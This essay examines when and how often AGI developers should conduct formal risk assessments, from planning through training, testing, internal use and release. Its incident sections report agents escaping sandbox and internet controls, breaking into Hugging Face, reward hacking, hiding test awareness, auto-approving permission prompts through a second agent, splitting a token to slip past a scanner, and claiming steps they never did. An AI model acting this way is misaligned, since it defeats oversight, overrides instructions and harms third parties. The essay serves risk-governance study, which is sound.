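# When and How Often AGI Developers Should Conduct Formal Risk Assessments

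## What a formal risk assessment is and the points at which one can be made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or outperform people across a broad range of mental work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are AGI developers because building it is their stated goal. Many researchers fear that such systems could cause catastrophes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophe" loosely to mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the social and political order. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have voiced the same fear, signing a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

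A formal risk assessment is a documented process in which a developer works out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and whether that risk is acceptable. The result goes out of date because developers keep changing their models, users find new uses for them, and the world around them changes. A developer therefore has to decide when to assess, how long to rely on the result, and what should prompt a new assessment.

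### The three steps

The usual template for a formal risk assessment is *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization wrote for organisations of any kind. It is guidance only, so companies cannot be certified for following it. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. The risk that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, one of the harms that developers worry about most, illustrates each step.

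Identification means finding a risk and describing its source, the event that would trigger it and the consequences. For example, the source might be a model's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. The event might be that someone with a little training gets past the model's refusals and obtains help with a step he had failed at. The consequence would be an outbreak. Koessler and Schuett suggest breaking "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" into the separate ways users could bypass each safeguard, because the risk is extremely hard to assess as a whole.

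The analysis step estimates the likelihood and severity of the risks identified in the first step. As an invented example, suppose that twenty groups a year try to make such a weapon and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 0.2%. If a model's help raises each group's chance to one in 2,000, the yearly chance rises to about 1%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. If safeguards stop three in four groups from getting that help, the increase falls to 0.2 points. In practice, nobody knows these inputs with such certainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that rare and severe harms leave little historical data, that analysts may have to rely on expert judgement instead, and that the limits of such judgement for advanced AI remain underexplored.

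Evaluation compares the result with a limit that the developer has set beforehand. If the limit in the example is 0.1 points a year, the model fails, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. ISO 31000 treats that response as a separate activity, called risk treatment. Other industries state such limits. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and leave out factors such as how many people want to do harm.

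Many developers judge *marginal* risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline varies and may be human performance, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A developer whose rival already sells an equally helpful model could put the added risk in the example at zero. If every company reasons like this, total risk can rise while each assessment finds little or no added risk. The baseline also shifts whenever a rival releases a new model, so an assessment can become outdated even if the developer has changed nothing.

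### Tests, arguments and documents

People often use "risk assessment" for things that are only parts or products of one. Most often, they confuse it with model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a developer might give a model several hundred questions about failed virology experiments and compare its score with that of trained virologists. The score is evidence for the analysis step, but it doesn't show how many people would misuse the ability, whether the safeguards would work, or how much risk the developer is prepared to accept. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues hold that evaluation results cannot express risk on their own. The score may also understate the model's ability, because testers sometimes give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have.

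A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its author has to defend a conclusion, whereas a risk assessor starts from an open question. In the weapon example, the author might argue that the model can't give useful help, or that it could but safeguards prevent anyone who asks from getting it.

In a risk report, a developer states the risks of its models, its safeguards and its judgement of what risk remains. A system card describes a particular model's tests, intended uses and limitations. Koessler and Schuett mention system cards as one possible way to record an assessment. The date on either document does not reliably show when the assessment took place. A system card published on release day may be based on tests run weeks earlier, on a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that differs from the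 version customers get.

### Why release is too late for the first assessment

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI systems, which can pose risks throughout their development, with aircraft, whose safety risks emerge once they start flying. A model in training is already a working program, and in the later stages it may be writing and running code on the developer's own machines, so a loss of control could in principle happen before any customer has used it. Koessler and Schuett list hazards a developer might look for before training begins, including a model that avoids being shut down, copies itself or gains access to the internet.

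Theft is the more ordinary route. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and every checkpoint contains a set of them. A thief who copies the file also avoids any filter the developer later adds to its public service. In the weapon example, the dangerous file exists from the day training produces the ability, which may be months before release.

The contrast with aircraft is one of degree, since test flights carry risk too. Release also still increases the risk of misuse by ordinary outsiders more than any other single step. But the contrast does mean that a developer that makes its only assessment just before release has already taken some of the risks it is about to assess.

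### The stages of a model's life and the decision at each

The stages below overlap in practice. Employees may be using one version of a model while training continues on the next.

| Stage | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer settles the budget, the data and the abilities it expects | Whether to build the model, from what data and behind what security |
| Small training runs | Teams train small models to predict how a large one will turn out | Whether to scale up, and what to change first |
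| Main training run | The model learns from a vast body of data | Whether to start; at each checkpoint, whether to go on, pause or tighten security |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | The developer rewards outputs or actions that score well, or trains further on selected examples | Which abilities to strengthen, and what tools the model may use while it practises |
| Testing | Staff and outsiders probe abilities and safeguards | Which tests are safe to run, and whether the results call for more work |
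| Internal use | Employees put the model to work, for example on writing code | Who may use it, for what, and with what permissions |
| Release | People outside the company get access | Who gets it, in what form and with which safeguards |
| Later updates | The developer trains the model further or gives it new tools | Whether the old assessment still covers the changed model |
| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model | When to withdraw it, and whether to guard or delete the weights |

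Koessler and Schuett say that a developer may need an assessment before any step of training, and they name four: the smaller runs, the final large run, fine-tuning and the evaluations themselves. Evaluations supply evidence for assessments, but they may also need one beforehand. In a serious test of dangerous ability, the testers have to try to get the model to do the most harmful things it can, often with tools and without its usual refusals, so somebody should first ask what would happen if they succeed.

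A company can assess a good deal at the planning stage, before the model exists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what the company already knows by then, including the computing power it will use, the content of the training data, the capabilities it expects and the teams that will do the testing. The list also covers the extent to which the data include biological sequences. In the weapon example, that is probably the easiest decision to change during planning, but it becomes hard to change once the main training run is over.

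Retirement gets little attention. Campos and colleagues describe a lifecycle with three phases, planning, training and post-deployment, but none for withdrawal. Yet stored weights can still be stolen after a model is withdrawn, and a developer that has published the weights cannot meaningfully retire the model.

### Standing assessments and assessments before a decision

Koessler and Schuett think a developer should assess risks before the decision at each of the nine stages and, ideally, also "in the abstract", with no particular decision in view. They suggest doing the second kind of assessment at the outset, to map the whole range of risks, then at regular intervals and whenever relevant circumstances change.

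A standing assessment of biological weapons covers who might want one, which steps most people who try fail at, and which of those steps an AI system could make easier. An assessment before release is used to decide whether a particular model, with its safeguards, may be released to particular users. It takes most of its reasoning from the standing assessment. Without one, the team working towards a release date would have to analyse the threat from scratch when the company is least willing to wait. The suitable methods also differ. Of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett review, they think scenario analysis works best as background, while checklists only make sense for a concrete decision.

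Neither assessing before decisions nor assessing on a schedule is enough on its own. A developer that assesses only before decisions has no reason to look again at a model it released a year ago and hasn't changed since, even if outsiders have found ways to get much more out of it. Better prompts and connections to other software, for example, can raise a model's abilities considerably without further training. Campos and colleagues call such gains post-training enhancements, and because of them want developers to repeat evaluations at fixed time intervals as well as after set increases in training computation. A developer that assesses only on scheduled dates can train and release a model between two of them without assessing it.

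It is less clear how much of the work can be done in advance. Campos and colleagues argue that most of it belongs in the planning phase, before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and developers are under less commercial pressure to cut corners than they are close to a launch. The later work would then be mainly measurement, plus open-ended attempts to find dangers that nobody had foreseen. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many harms emerge only downstream, when other companies build a model into their products and large numbers of people use it. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if the early work is treated as a draft. A developer can decide in the planning phase how much risk of a biological attack it will accept, but it cannot know then how users will get round safeguards that do not exist yet.

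### What experts and companies had endorsed by 2024

The idea of assessing risks at several points in a model's life had wide support early on, at least in general terms. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of these, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment, and nobody disagreed. Koessler and Schuett report that 94% agreed they should do so before training. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public information that any developer was assessing risks before training.

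Support was weaker at the less visible points. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), assessment before deployment averaged 1.9 and assessment before training 1.6. The statement that developers should treat significant updates like new models averaged 1.1, with 13.7% of respondents disagreeing, and the statement that they should treat internal use like external deployment averaged 1.0. Each of these last two statements combined a call for an assessment with a broader demand for similar treatment. A respondent could easily want the first without the second, so the lower averages should not be read as opposition to assessment.

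The survey records opinion in one small field in one spring, and about half of the respondents worked at AGI developers. The researchers chose whom to invite and concede that they probably favoured people they knew. They did not ask for reasons, and they deliberately kept the statements abstract, which they suspect increased agreement. The statements also did not specify when developers should adopt each practice, so one respondent may have meant "now" and another "as we approach AGI". Respondents almost all agreed that developers should assess risk before training, but they may still disagree widely about how thorough the assessment should be and what should follow from it.

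A year later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 firms from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe made a similar promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown by February 2025. The first commitment, as worded in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is to assess risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The agreement is voluntary, though laws have since attached duties to some of the same points.

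The words "as appropriate" let each company judge for itself whether an assessment is needed at the earlier stages, though they don't qualify the assessment before deployment. The sentence also sets no interval for repeating the earlier assessments. Cost is a weak excuse for skipping them if Belfield is right that companies already have the relevant information before a run begins and that writing it down would cost a small fraction of the run.

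## Assessing risk before and during training

The Seoul commitments do not specify what an assessment before or during training should contain. Koessler and Schuett name four occasions that can serve as a procedure: the smaller runs, the final large run, fine-tuning and the evaluations. The evidence improves with each occasion, but the company has by then made more of the decisions that the evidence might have changed.

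### Before the small runs

An assessor should first check that none of the small training runs could itself produce a dangerous model, because a trial run at a leading developer may use more computing power than the developer used to train its best model a few years earlier. This check is usually quick. If the planned computing power, data and tools resemble those of a model the company has already tested, most of the earlier assessment still applies.

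It takes longer to decide what the small runs should measure. Developers make forecasts with scaling laws, which are formulas that they fit to the results of past runs. A common one is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the computing power that goes into training, and E is the error that would remain however much computing power the developer added. The developer estimates E, a and b from the small runs and then puts in the C of the large one. Campos and colleagues want developers to use scaling laws to anticipate which danger levels a model will probably reach, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

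A model's error in predicting text is a poor guide to any particular danger. To forecast a dangerous ability, a company must give every small model the same test of that ability and extrapolate from the scores. Suppose that models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power answer 5%, 12% and 24% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, and that the main run will use 1,000 units. Those scores could support a forecast anywhere from 35% to 45%. If the company's capability threshold is 40%, the company can't tell from the forecast whether the model will cross it, and should prepare as though it will.

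Small runs can also test a remedy, such as removing certain biology papers from the training data. The company can train two models that differ only in whether their data include those papers, then measure how much of the ability disappears without them. The result can change what data goes into the main run, the decision this first assessment is best placed to influence.

### Before the main run

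Here the assessor asks whether the company could cope with the model if it reached the top of the forecast range. Campos and colleagues propose that developers answer using pairs of numbers set in advance. In their hypothetical example, once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must have security level 3 in place to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The levels come from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND, on which 5 is the most secure.

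Suppose the small runs suggest a score between 50% and 70% and the company is at level 2. It can postpone the run, shrink it, or start training and stop at the first checkpoint that scores, say, 45%. Campos and colleagues say the company must pause development if it cannot reach the required level of protection.

Belfield suggests checking whether the computing power, length of the run, dataset size and expected abilities in such forecasts are consistent with each other. A company that plans a far bigger run but predicts no new abilities should be able to explain why. He also thinks companies could state before training how many weeks testers will have. If testers get only two days before the launch date, their results have little chance of changing anything.

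Companies sometimes postpone a main training run. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. So a leading developer can manage a delay of that length before training, whether or not a risk assessment prompted this one.

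### Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

By this point the company has a trained model it can test, but the model's behaviour may still change a great deal. If the model can get a high score in reinforcement learning by cheating, training may teach it to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

The assessor has to examine the training tasks as well as the model. They need to check whether the model can get a passing score on a task without doing it, what it can access from the machine it trains on, and how quickly someone could stop it. The company might then remove faulty tasks, take away tools, add monitoring or pause the training run.

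OpenAI cancelled the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later models from it, so it evidently thinks that different training could make the result acceptable. If so, assessing the base model alone could not have settled whether the finished model would be safe.

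### Before the evaluations themselves

Before a test, testers need to work out what the model might try if it got stuck, as well as what would happen if it succeeded at a dangerous task. They already have a good deal of evidence, including how the model misbehaved in training, which safeguards they plan to switch off, what other systems the test machines can reach, and how many of the tasks have no known solution. Depending on what they conclude, they can run the test, change the set-up or wait.

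OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several of the company's models could break into computer systems. During the test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a company that assessed models only before release would not have assessed it.

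OpenAI could have known several of the relevant facts in advance. For 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. Of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198. An assessor who asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task might have removed those tasks, or given the agents a way to report that they were stuck.

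The testers had also switched off many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. Switching off some of them makes sense, because a model that refuses to attack anything will look harmless whatever its ability. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Monitoring doesn't lower a model's score, but OpenAI did not monitor these tests, even though it had monitors for many of its training runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight while investigating.

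The company also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and accessing the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how extensive the messaging was. They closed the gaps they had found, and testing resumed. OpenAI's security team first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and traced it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. Resuming the tests was a separate decision, and a short assessment at that point could have checked whether the people who approved it had received every known warning.

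An assessment might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand and believed it worked, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. An assessor might well have approved the isolation, but would have had less reason to approve running the tests without monitoring. Most of the detail about the incident comes from OpenAI itself. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on site for six days, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the groups could not query the model involved.

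### How much anyone can know before a model exists

The earliest assessments are partly guesswork, because there is no model to measure. Belfield concedes that training can produce surprises even when experts have made their best predictions. Scaling laws predict general performance better than they predict whether a model will deceive its users, and developers can't test safeguards on a model that doesn't exist yet.

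The developer may even be wrong about how a model could cause harm. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. An analyst who assumed that a model could help a weapon-maker only with what it had learned in training would have missed that it could also help by using papers the user supplied. A tidy early assessment could then make the company overconfident.

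Campos and colleagues would leave only measurement and the search for surprises until the model exists. Before the model is finished, a company can describe how harm could occur, set its thresholds and predict which safeguards it will need, and they argue that doing this work early shortens later delays.

I think the objection confuses measurement with assessment.

Much of the risk of a training run depends on facts about the company, such as how well it guards the weights, what the model will be able to access, who is monitoring the run, and who can stop it. In the Hugging Face case, finding out that the monitors were off did not require a forecast of the model's ability. The objection does hold for the model's own abilities and tendencies, for which early assessors can only give a range and state what would change it.

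The claim that early work is cheaper is harder to judge. Let S be the cost of building a safeguard, W the cost of the waiting if the company builds it only once the need is clear, and p the chance that the model will need it. Building early costs S. Building late costs S + W, but only if the need arises, so on average it costs p × (S + W). Early work is therefore cheaper when

p > S / (S + W)

If a safeguard costs $10 million and the delay from waiting to build it would cost another $40 million, the company should build early whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of needing it. This calculation leaves out any harm that happens while the safeguard is missing, which would lower that threshold. It also assumes the company knows which safeguard to build. If half of the safeguards built early turn out to be the wrong ones, building early is much less attractive.

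OpenAI's experience suggests that W can be large. On 18 August 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It said the cost and delay to its research were great. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of its next model, Astra, had been delayed by several weeks.

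But OpenAI would have had to pay for much of this work no matter when it did it. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and starting earlier would not reduce that share. So Campos and colleagues are probably right that early work saves time. Whether it also lowers the total cost depends on how often the forecasts are wrong, which OpenAI's experience that summer isn't enough to establish.

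### Testing checkpoints

Once training starts, a developer can replace forecasts with measurements by giving each checkpoint the same tests and comparing the scores. In an early comparison of developers' policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that they typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

If a company tests only the finished model, it finds out about a dangerous ability late. Suppose a model crosses the threshold for help with biological weapons in the sixth week of a twelve-week run. For the remaining six weeks, the company would be protecting dangerous weights with security chosen for a weaker model. A test in week six would have let the company pause training or tighten security.

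A single test at the end also doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that training had reinforced the model's attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of its tools, and that these attempts had become more frequent during the run. Severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also become more frequent. If OpenAI had tracked these rates during the run, it could have looked for the faulty tasks before the run finished. The pattern might have been harder to recognise then, though, because the investigators who later reviewed the run already knew what to look for.

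A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tracked this "evaluation awareness" through one experimental reinforcement learning run and found that it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Testing only the final version would not have revealed the increase.

A model that gets better at recognising tests can appear safer without behaving better in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Testers will see misbehaviour in 4.9% of cases if it recognises 2% of the tests, and in about 4.0% if it recognises 20.6%. The developer could easily credit its safety training with the improvement, although the model would behave no better with real users. One experimental run can't show how fast awareness grows in other models, and researchers can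 count only the recognition they are able to detect. Still, the result is a good reason to measure awareness alongside misbehaviour at every checkpoint.

Checkpoint tests can underestimate a model's ability, because an unfinished model may follow instructions badly. Campos and colleagues want tests to give an upper estimate of ability, with as much effort as a determined attacker would make, which can mean giving the checkpoint extra training just for the test. This takes time, and the main run may have moved on before the results arrive. A sensible compromise is to run quick tests often and to test thoroughly when a result reaches an alarm level set well below the threshold.

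Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. Running those same tests on twenty checkpoints would probably not have caught the failures either.

### What OpenAI changed after the incident

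The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only once a model reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. This rule probably did not apply to the research model behind the Hugging Face incident. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and OpenAI named a different model, Astra, as the one that might be Critical.

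In August 2026 OpenAI moved more of its safeguards into training. It paused internal work on Astra wherever security did not yet meet its new requirements. It also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI later explained that a model acting without authorisation is a danger during internal development as well as after release.

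The company also said that it now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour was aligned, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. It promised to revise its framework to match. But the August statement does not specify how much evidence a run needs to continue, so an outsider could not tell whether a particular run had met the requirement.

In September, despite the new controls, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls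 that an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic had earlier published sketches of safety cases and said that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. OpenAI ties the safety case to the recurring decision of whether to continue a training run. This requires a developer to set in advance the points at which it will make that decision.

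According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that agents cannot alter, and let an alert pause a run automatically. Developers would also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own containment and find its gaps, but only after a safety analysis. The July incident showed the need for this kind of assessment before testing.

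Developers would also track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set levels of awareness that block further progress. These limits could backfire if a developer met them by training the model to stop mentioning its suspicions. The guidelines address a similar problem by keeping automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning.

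The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They don't cover internal use, release, or pretraining, where the choice of data determines much of the biology a model learns. thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. That judgement is fair, since the guidelines describe what OpenAI thinks developers should do and can't show how much of it the company already does.

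By November OpenAI had made some of this a condition for moving a model forward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also says that frontier training should be done without live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment. But training and testing both belong to the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage comes too late to decide whether to begin either. The documentation OpenAI called for in September would partly address this.

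OpenAI has since proposed a rule for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability, InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. They would base these levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

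This is practical for assessments before training because perplexity follows directly from the error that scaling laws forecast, so a company could estimate before a run whether the model will cross the threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous during reinforcement learning while its perplexity hardly changed, and a company that relied on perplexity alone would see no reason for a new assessment. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

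## Assessing risk before internal use and before release

A developer has to decide whether its own staff may use a nearly finished model and whether anyone else may, and the answers can differ. In February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, it released the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive security work.

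When a company should assess a risk depends on the kind of risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how its members test models, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a significant concern only once a model is widely available. A company can leave some of its work on that risk until close to release, but not its work on loss of control.

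### Why internal use needs its own assessment

Employees often connect a model to systems that customers' copies can't reach. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, private code and model weights. A model that helps write training code could damage its successors in ways that are hard to trace. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in an October 2026 filing ahead of its planned share offering. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company also acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

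Insiders may also use versions that the public never gets. Testers, for example, work with a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual safeguards. An assessment that relies on the public product's filters does not show what an employee could do with this variant. The same problem can arise with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for eleven months.

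Outsiders find many of a released model's faults by using it, but they can't do this with an internal one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what they might find if given access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will have access to some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

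Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an internal "Model 2" that, according to Constantin, the company has no plans to release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. An assessment done only before release would miss such models, as it would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

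Internal use can also affect people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact, but the people who run those websites had no say in whether its models were ready to use.

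Delaney and colleagues propose assessing the means, motive and opportunity of both the model and the people who use it. For the model, an assessor would ask whether it could sabotage code unnoticed, whether it tries to when testers stage an opportunity, and what it can reach without anyone watching. For employees, the assessor would look at how much more the model could help a malicious insider than public models can, how the company vets its staff, and how many people have each level of access.

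They leave out most theft by outside hackers, because stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a released one. That seems reasonable, since the danger of theft begins during training. They include released models that employees use with fewer filters or wider access, so a company can't skip the internal assessment just because the model has passed the release assessment.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

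Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version of a model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that Anthropic added a 24-hour testing period, which the model's system card describes. During that time, only a small group could test the first usable version, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model can act on a computer.

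Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents and pressed the model to steal weights and cryptographic keys. They also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They altered one copy to suppress its awareness of being tested. Research leaders reviewed the combined findings before they lifted the block.

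The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model had refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at carrying out side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Staff got access on 24 February.

The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Its monitoring also picked up similar but smaller cases. In one, the model was blocked from switching off permission prompts, so it started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key automatically. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

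Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Its fuller assessment of misalignment risk (Anthropic, 2026) has the same date. Outsiders therefore did not see the company's case that internal use was safe until the model had been in use for six weeks.

A day is enough to catch blatant failures. If the model had readily helped to steal its own weights, the testers would probably have found out. Rare failures are much harder to rule out, and some arithmetic shows why. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its responses, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n independent responses is

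1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, testers need about 3/p responses, where p is the proportion of responses containing that failure. During internal use, Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need at least 1.5 million. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the test responses resemble real work and testers recognise every failure.

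Mythos Preview was most worrying in long sessions, which are also the hardest to imitate in a test. IBTimes UK reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The longest would not have finished within a 24-hour review. Anthropic also notes that restricting access to a few people kept the review safe but meant that they tried far fewer kinds of work than the whole staff later would.

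A third problem is that a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. Mythos Preview appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on every test that isolated a model's tendencies. The added risk came from its greater ability and the new uses staff found for it. If a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does five times as much damage, the expected damage is two and a half times as high.

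A 24-hour review can justify letting a limited number of people use a model under close monitoring, but not connecting it to systems where one rare mistake couldn't be undone. Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse check, but thinks it was worth having and plans to repeat it with rehearsals and more realistic tests. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review process before internal deployment, so the step has at least lasted beyond one model.

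### OpenAI's pause of internal use

OpenAI had a similar surprise with a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company began with limited, monitored internal use, and in July 2026 it explained what happened next.

In one case, staff had asked the model to improve the training of a small language model as part of a public contest, and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the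 method and used it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step might have looked harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

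Monitoring and limited access made this pause possible, and OpenAI had a specific test to run before ending it. But the evidence for restarting is weaker than it sounds, because the safeguards were tested on the kinds of failure that had inspired them. Those tests provide little evidence about how the safeguards would handle new kinds. OpenAI didn't report what share of failures the safeguards caught, and its list of low-severity failures they missed includes the model trying and failing to log in to other employees' computing environments.

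The improvement also didn't extend to testing. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its security team traced the Hugging Face break-in to the company's own unmonitored tests. An assessment of how staff use a model doesn't cover how testers use it, even within the same company.

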